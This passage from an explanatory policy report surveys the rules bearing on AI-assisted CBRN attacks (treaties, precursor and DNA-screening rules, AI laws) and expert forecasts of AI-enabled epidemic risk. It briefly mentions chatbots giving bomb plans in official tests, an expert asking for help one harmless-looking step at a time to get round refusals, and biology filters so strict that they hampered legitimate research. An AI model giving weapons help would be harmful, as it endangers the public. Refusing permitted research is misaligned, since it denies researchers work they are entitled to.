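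Laws against making or possessing these weapons let police investigate and arrest a group while it is still preparing an attack. Japan had no specific law against making sarin until April 1995, a month after Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway.

The resolution is weak on enforcement. A Security Council committee reviews states' reports on their own laws, but it cannot inspect a laboratory or fine a government that neglects its duties.

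### Radiological weapons and explosives

No treaty bans radiological weapons, such as dirty bombs, or specifically forbids governments to stockpile them. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed a ban in 1979, but negotiators never agreed on a text. A 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism does require its members to make it a crime for a person to use radioactive material to kill, injure or cause serious damage, which would include setting off a dirty bomb.

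Security for the radioactive sources in hospitals and factories depends on national licensing. The IAEA's code of conduct for these sources is voluntary. Good licensing would have done more than a weapons ban to prevent the accident at Goiânia.

Separate rules cover explosives and precursors, the ordinary chemicals that can go into them. Since February 2021, an EU regulation has restricted which precursors shops may sell to the public, and at what strength. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours.

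US controls on dangerous chemicals are weaker than they were a few years ago. A federal programme that required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against theft and attack lapsed in July 2023, when Congress did not renew it. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* reports that the Department of Homeland Security, in its 2024 recommendations on AI, warned about "known limitations" in the country's biological and chemical security rules and pointed to a remedy that has little to do with software.

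### Orders for synthetic DNA

DNA suppliers that screen orders do roughly what the EU asks of shops that sell precursors. They check the sequence for known dangers and check who the customer is, then fill the order, investigate or refuse. Chemists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and within a few years companies had software for voluntary screening. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), American practice has since developed through a series of reactions to events.

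In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack calls the result "largely an honor system". His company makes synthetic DNA and screens its orders. He wants Congress to regulate the industry because, he says, a supplier that skips screening may win the customer.

**United States.** ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, an official page, records that the government made screening a condition of its research funding in April 2024, and that President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the rules a year later. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main duties, which take full effect in October 2027:

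- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, only from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen orders above a short minimum length, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, must test the screening programs and the suppliers, who previously vouched for themselves.
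- Benchtop machines must refuse jobs that a verified program has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, even if only one researcher was at fault. This should give universities a strong reason to comply. The policy covers only recipients of federal money, so it does not apply to private companies or people working at home without federal funding. A later administration could rewrite the policy, and NIST's work depends on funding from Congress.

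**Britain.** The government published voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2024. In 2026, ministers were considering a law that would require laboratories to verify that their customers are legitimate and to report suspicious requests, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.

**European Union.** The European Commission proposed mandatory biosecurity checks for suppliers in its draft Biotech Act of December 2025. A Commission proposal is not binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

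A customer refused DNA in one country might order it from another. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers are Chinese, and proposes that the American and Chinese governments discuss screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about American rules, since foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. That incentive should work on large exporters, but it gives small suppliers with only local customers no reason to change.

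*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds biosecurity work, calls for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders by 2030, and for 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90 per cent refers to the suppliers that screen, about 72 per cent of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order (0.8 × 0.9), which still leaves gaps. The paper therefore also calls for preventing attackers from identifying the weak suppliers.

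They also warn that advances in laboratory methods and AI agents mean many current screening programs need improvement, and that screening may one day become less reliable than they had hoped. Sentinel has started a second program to secure other parts of the supply chain, including contract laboratories and live pathogens.

### AI laws that name CBRN weapons

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, can spread widely, and could significantly affect the EU market through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. The definition sets no casualty threshold. The Act's introductory text mentions CBRN risks, including the possibility that models could make weapons easier to develop.

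The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act is more specific. It covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious people, or significantly increase the damage they could do, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model foreseeably and materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model giving expert-level help to create or release a CBRN weapon. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the casualty threshold at 100 people, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law.

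| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025 for new general-purpose models; fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Casualty figure | None | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Under the Code, 10 days if someone has died | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
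| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois has a measure of its own, SB 315, which also names CBRN weapons.

Many real attacks would not reach the figure of 50 casualties, though it is far lower than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The 2001 anthrax letters fell well short of 50. The 1984 Oregon salad-bar attack might have too, since only about 45 of its hundreds of victims went to hospital.

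SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This protects developers from blame when a model repeats a textbook, but it is unclear whether the exclusion covers a chatbot that gathers scattered facts into a plan, as chatbots did in the GAO's tests. SB 53 probably would not cover the GAO's bomb plans anyway, because its weapons clause does not mention explosives.

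Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of its risk assessments. They must also send California's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers.

California can fine a company for breaking the framework it wrote, which gives legal weight to promises that used to be voluntary. But the company can change the framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, so Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause would still have been lawful.

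Neither state can block a release on the grounds that the model is too dangerous. The original New York bill would have banned releases that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments removed the ban. The EU's Code goes further, since companies that sign it commit to go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. They set their own criteria for "acceptable", though the Commission can question those criteria. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but the EU's AI Act still applies to it.

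A company with a turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of up to $600 million in Europe, but at most $1 million, or 0.005 per cent of that turnover, for a single violation in California. Bad publicity and the risk of lawsuits probably do more than the fine to keep large companies honest in California.

### The White House accord and Congress

The federal government has relied on voluntary measures for AI models. In June 2026 President Trump called on companies to give the government access to their models but did not require them to seek approval, according to The Straits Times. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor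 and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord has no legal force.

An outside auditor could still be useful, because Anthropic's current policy requires external review only in narrow circumstances. How useful the auditor would be depends on what it is allowed to see and publish.

Since the GAO published its chatbot tests on 18 November 2026, Congress has planned hearings but passed no law in response. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the tests, will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January. She says one of its first hearings will cover AI risks. She has also called for legislation, though MeriTalk's account of her statement does not mention a specific bill.

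Members of Congress had already proposed several bills. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. Developers that refused would face daily fines. Neither state law gives a government agency the chance to examine a model before its release.

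DNA screening has wider support. Senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) explains that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen both orders and customers. A narrower bill is before the House. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among those who signed an open letter in June asking for a law that requires screening. DNA manufacturers signed too, so the support does not come only from AI companies, which have an interest in a rule whose costs fall on another industry.

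Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. NTI wants the new Congress to merge the two screening bills into one that covers every supplier selling in the American market, whoever the buyer is.

### Which step does each rule act on?

| Rule | Step in the path to an attack | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons treaties | Production by states | No inspectors for biological weapons; no ban on radiological ones |
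| Resolution 1540 and national criminal laws | Obtaining materials and preparing in secret | Uneven enforcement |
| Precursor rules | Obtaining materials for explosives | Controls differ between countries |
| DNA screening | Obtaining materials for some biological attacks | Private buyers in the US; voluntary rules elsewhere |
| AI laws | Getting useful answers from a model | No power in either state to block a release |

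Rules on materials have an advantage over rules on models, because they still work after somebody has published a dangerous model or found a way past its filters. Halving the chance that an attacker obtains the materials halves the chance of a successful attack. A law that requires a developer to publish its safety plan lowers the chance of a successful attack only if publishing it leads the developer to add protections it would otherwise have left out.

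But DNA screening does nothing about chemicals, bombs, or microbes taken from nature or stolen from a laboratory. Chatbot safeguards and precursor rules matter more for bombs, and the AI laws barely mention bombs. Hersman and Nelson warn that a safety system built to detect only the next pandemic could miss someone who is practicing for a biological attack by working on a chemical or explosive one.

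The AI laws also largely miss biological design tools, because they use computing power to decide which models to cover. California's law applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. ESM3, a protein-design model, took about 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of California's. The Commission can designate a general-purpose model below its threshold as posing systemic risk, but a tool that only designs proteins may not count as general-purpose. Computing power is easy to measure and using it spares small companies, but it is a poor measure of a specialised tool's capabilities with viruses.

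Another gap is that neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 requires an AI company to report a user who asks for help with a weapon. OpenAI could therefore suspend the accounts of people who had asked about poisons without reporting them to anyone. By contrast, the new American policy requires DNA suppliers to report suspicious orders that they cannot resolve, and the screening programs must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Requiring AI companies to report every alarming question would overwhelm the police, but a narrower duty could cover users who also say whom they want to kill.

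## How likely is AI-assisted mass harm, and why do experts disagree?

Whether these laws are too weak or too strict depends on how likely an AI-assisted attack is. Nobody can measure that, and specialists' estimates differ more than a hundredfold. Nearly all published estimates concern epidemics, because a contagious disease could kill millions without a state's arsenal. There seem to be no comparable forecasts for AI-assisted chemical, radiological or explosive attacks.

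### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute calls its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* the largest study of expert views on the subject. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a TIME article that Wish Pittsburgh republished.

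Each person estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then re-estimated it assuming AI had gained one of 13 abilities, and again assuming governments and companies had added safeguards.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 | Expected deaths, at 100,000 per epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | 1,500 |
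| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 400 |

The last column is each probability multiplied by 100,000: 0.003 × 100,000 = 300 and 0.015 × 100,000 = 1,500. These are long-run averages, and in most years nobody would die. If the yearly chance stayed at 0.3 per cent, such an epidemic would happen about once every 330 years, and the chance of at least one in a decade would be 3 per cent. At 1.5 per cent, it would happen about once every 67 years, and the chance in a decade would be 14 per cent.

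The drop to 0.4 per cent should be measured from 1.25 per cent, because the institute asked about safeguards in the influenza scenario. Both figures apply to a hypothetical world in which AI has already taught a great many people to make a virus.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent did not expect AI to match the virologists on the virology test until after 2030. The institute checked with SecureBio, which had designed the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed.

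The safeguards have arrived more slowly. The forecasters had to assume that the leading models were all closed, that developers had made them hard to trick, and that major economies required DNA suppliers to screen both customers and orders. In late 2026 anyone can download a model that outscores virologists, and the new American screening policy covers only buyers with federal money. The 0.4 per cent estimate therefore assumes much stronger safeguards than those in place today.

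### Why these figures are judgements

Nobody can check a forecast of a 0.3 per cent chance of mass harm in 2028 from that year's outcome alone, because a year without mass harm would fit an estimate of 1.5 per cent almost as well. Weather forecasters can check a 30 per cent chance of rain by counting how often it rained on the days they gave that forecast.

A median also doesn't show how far apart the forecasters are. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, a paper from the institute by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. The median was again 0.3 per cent for 2028, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 per cent to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage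 even if they killed fewer than 100,000 people. The figures therefore cannot show how much of the risk comes from deliberate attacks, let alone from attacks with AI help.

The two surveys are also hard to reconcile. The first group said the risk would rise to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the virologists. AI had done so by the time of the second survey, but the second group still estimated the risk at 0.3 per cent. The groups contained different people, so the comparison is rough, but forecasters may react less to a high test score than they expect to.

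The forecasters also changed their estimates little in response to laboratory evidence. Parry and colleagues surveyed them again after the 2025 trial in which beginners with AI finished a set of laboratory tasks no more often than beginners without it. Of the 65 who responded, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. When the forecasters were asked to imagine a future trial in which AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed, their median rose to only 0.7 per cent. Most of them evidently thought that a beginner would need much more than laboratory skill to cause an epidemic.

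Experts have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on the virology test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. The virologists in the second survey were the least accurate. Their median prediction was that 40 per cent of the AI group would finish, but only 5 per cent did. Superforecasters predicted 16 per cent. The groups of forecasters were small, so their ranking is uncertain, but deep knowledge of the science evidently did not make people good at predicting what novices could do.

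The expected death toll is even less certain than the probability, because 100,000 deaths is only the minimum for an event to count. In his estimate of the risk from lone attackers, Righetti uses a central figure of 2.5 million deaths for an epidemic that takes hold. Applying that figure to the first survey would raise the expected deaths from 300 and 1,500 a year to 7,500 and 37,500.

Righetti's own model, which leaves out accidents and states, gives about 2,000 expected deaths a year without further AI help and 14,000 if AI greatly helps novices. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed it estimated 2,000 and 8,000. That agreement is mildly reassuring, but the reviewers had seen his analysis, so their estimates were not independent.

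Rarer and worse outcomes can outweigh all of this. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts forecasts about genetically engineered pandemics, with or without AI, into expected deaths. The superforecasters' answers imply that such pandemics would kill an average of 0.0041 per cent of humanity a year, or about 330,000 people, while the experts' answers imply 0.046 per cent, or about 3.7 million. Half of the experts' total comes from a 0.0228 per cent yearly chance that a pandemic kills everyone. That chance alone accounts for more expected deaths than all the superforecasters' scenarios combined, though nobody has any experience to base it on.

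### The sceptics' case

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that information was never the main barrier to biological weapons. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she points out that since the 1980s people have predicted that one technology after another, including synthetic biology and the gene-editing method CRISPR, would put such weapons within reach of untrained people. In her view, the hard part has always been building practical skill and making every stage of a programme work together. Past false alarms are a good reason to ask for evidence this time, but they are weaker evidence about AI itself, because a chatbot can answer a beginner's questions and earlier laboratory tools could not.

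Another argument is that biological weapons suit almost no attacker's goals. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience. They told her that an attacker can neither aim a virus nor choose when it spreads, and that vaccinating one's own side would reveal the plan. For almost any goal, a bomb, a gun, a chemical or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable. AI also makes those attacks easier to plan, so it gives an attacker little reason to switch to biological weapons.

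This argument is convincing for groups with goals such as territory or a change of government, but less so for the rare person who wants to kill as many people as possible. It also does little to ease concern about explosives, since it implies that AI could help people who choose ordinary weapons. Olvera accepts that the calculation could change, for example if automated laboratories reduced the skill an attacker needs.

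Sceptics also criticise the research. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed studies of chatbots and of biological design tools and found them early, often speculative, and limited in their methods and openness. Many of the alarming demonstrations also had no comparison group. That objection has weakened somewhat since 2024 because newer trials have comparison groups. These trials found large gains on written questions but no clear gain in the laboratory, so they don't fully support either side.

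### The case for concern

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that biology is "by far the area I'm most worried about", according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). He cited how much destruction it could cause and how hard it is to defend against. His commercial interest in AI could bias him either way, because a warning makes his product sound powerful but also invites regulation.

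In 2023, to illustrate the danger, the biologist Kevin Esvelt asked ChatGPT how to assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death, put the unassembled biological pieces in test tubes, and had a colleague take them to a White House meeting. The demonstration showed that a chatbot's answer could lead to real materials. But Esvelt was already an expert, and nobody did the laboratory work, which sceptics consider the hardest stage.

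Others think that this stage is getting easier too. Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?* quotes an article by RAND president Jason Matheny, Greg McKelvey and others, who accept that some attackers lack access to the right laboratories but say such barriers are "falling apart". Seth Donoughe, who worked on the forecasting study, told TIME that the expertise needed to start a pandemic could become accessible to "many, many more people".

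Models also improve faster than researchers can test them. *Bio hazards* (2026), an article in The Economist, notes that four new frontier models with better biological abilities came out in the six months it took to publish the laboratory trial. Joe Torres, who helped run the trial, said the newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong DNA sequences, one of the faults that had held his participants back. Trial results, whether reassuring or alarming, therefore apply to older models by the time they are published.

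Anthropic recently found that biologists with doctorates worked faster and wrote better plans for complex virology experiments with its models than with the internet alone. Every plan still contained an error serious enough to make the experiment fail. An expert might find and fix such an error in the laboratory, but a beginner probably could not.

The final argument for concern is that AI could increase the number of people able to cause mass harm. Righetti estimates that the world has about 20 million science and engineering graduates without a doctorate in laboratory biology, and that about 1 per cent of them, or 200,000 people, could make a virus. In his hypothetical scenario, AI raises this to 11 per cent, or 2.2 million. He also assumes that very few of them would try, with 0.03 attempts a year per million capable people, rising to 0.06 with AI. On those figures, graduates would make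 about one attempt every 170 years without AI and one every seven or eight years with it. Police would stop some attempts and others would fail, but a single successful attempt with a contagious disease could be enough to cause mass harm.

### Where exactly do they disagree?

Some of the disagreement arises because experts are answering different questions. David Manheim told Transformer that "biorisk is not one thing". Someone who doubts that a chatbot could teach a novice to make a virus may still worry about what a design tool could do for a government laboratory.

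Olvera asked two specialists how many Americans have the means to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and more if industry is included. Michael Montague, a biosecurity researcher, started from a larger group but estimated only 40 to 70. They disagreed about how hard the last stage of the laboratory work is and whether colleagues would notice a long secret project. If Montague is right, AI could multiply the number of capable people many times over and the total would still be small. If Sharkey is right, thousands of capable people have chosen not to attack, which suggests that a lack of motive has protected the world more than a lack of skill.

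Righetti thinks further research will struggle to reduce the uncertainty about how many people would try to use an epidemic weapon. He found roughly two people with science degrees in 30 years who might have chosen one if they could have made it, which comes to about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates. He also considered the rate at which Americans try to assassinate their president, about 0.1 per million. He chose 0.03 for science graduates, ten times that for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, and 0.01 for everyone else. The public record may miss many people with such intentions. There have been about eight publicly known ricin incidents in the United States this century, but some specialists told him that the true number of people with such intentions was over ten a year. Governments may know more, but they rarely publish it.

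The dispute over how much hands-on skill matters gets the most attention, but it may explain less of the disagreement than people assume. The forecasters who best predicted the laboratory trial put the risk of an outbreak at 0.18 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for the whole group. That gap is small compared with the 200-fold range among all the answers, so most of the range probably comes from other judgements, such as how many people would try and how far a released microbe would spread.

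One open question is whether AI helps novices or trained people more. Refusals and filters on popular chatbots address much of the problem if novices gain most. These safeguards matter less if trained people do, because an expert can ask for help with one harmless-looking step at a time or use an open-weight model. Researchers have mostly tested novices so far, and randomised laboratory trials of trained people would help to settle the question.

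### The International AI Safety Report's assessment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, concludes that AI systems can give detailed help with biological and chemical weapons and can reduce the expertise an attacker needs. It finds "substantial uncertainty" about how much this raises the actual risk, because an attacker would still need equipment, controlled materials and the ability to carry out difficult procedures. It does not estimate the probability of an attack.

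Their evidence for a large effect is narrower than it may appear. It consists mainly of test scores and Anthropic's own trial of Claude Opus 4, which used stand-in tasks. They dismiss the earlier trials that found little or no effect as small, possibly unrepresentative and quickly outdated. That criticism is fair, but the report came out in February 2026, too early to include the much larger laboratory trial published that month, which also found no significant effect on its main outcome.

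Bengio and his colleagues also explain why better evidence is hard to get. A study that had people make a real weapon could break national laws or the weapons conventions, and publishing its results might help an attacker. Researchers therefore use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments also keep much of what they know about state programmes secret. Most tests examine one AI tool at a time, whereas a real project might combine several. Bengio's team says it is unclear whether the tests make the risk look larger or smaller than it is.

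### Acting before there is proof

The report calls the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early could lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave people unprotected, as the legal blog Inside Privacy explains. The report makes no specific recommendations, so readers on both sides can cite it.

The case for acting early is that some mistakes can't be reversed. A company can loosen a filter that turns out to be too strict, as Anthropic did with its biology filters in August 2026, but nobody can recall a published model or a contagious disease. *Bio hazards* suggests that developers may need to release models more slowly, and withhold any model with a big jump in dangerous biological ability until researchers know how much it could help someone cause harm.

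Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks governments should not make regulation their first response to a new technology. She argues that exaggerating threats leads to rules that hold back medicine and to costly programmes that achieve little, like several American biosecurity projects after the 2001 attacks. She would first observe what scientists can and cannot do with AI in real laboratories. But she supports other controls, including stronger export controls and on-site inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, because they disrupt secret programmes whatever technology those programmes use.

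Sørensen (2026) writes in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* that Anthropic's limits on biology have frustrated many people doing legitimate research, including hobbyists. If such limits slow the development of a medicine, patients it would have saved may die, and nobody will be able to identify them.

In the survey's influenza scenario, safeguards and screening lowered the forecast yearly risk from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent. That would prevent about 850 expected deaths a year if an epidemic killed 100,000 people, and about 21,000 if it killed 2.5 million. If the same measures also caused 5,000 deaths a year by slowing medical research, to use an invented figure, they would save lives overall only if the epidemic were the larger one. People who agree on how likely an attack is can therefore still disagree about precautions, because they expect different death tolls.

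Some safeguards also disrupt research more than others. Screening DNA orders delays a few customers, while a filter that blocks virology questions affects everyone in the field. Bengio and his colleagues list other protections, such as better disease surveillance, antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and measures to reduce infection indoors. These would cost public money, but they would not stop scientists from asking questions, and they would save lives in natural outbreaks even if the sceptics are right about AI.
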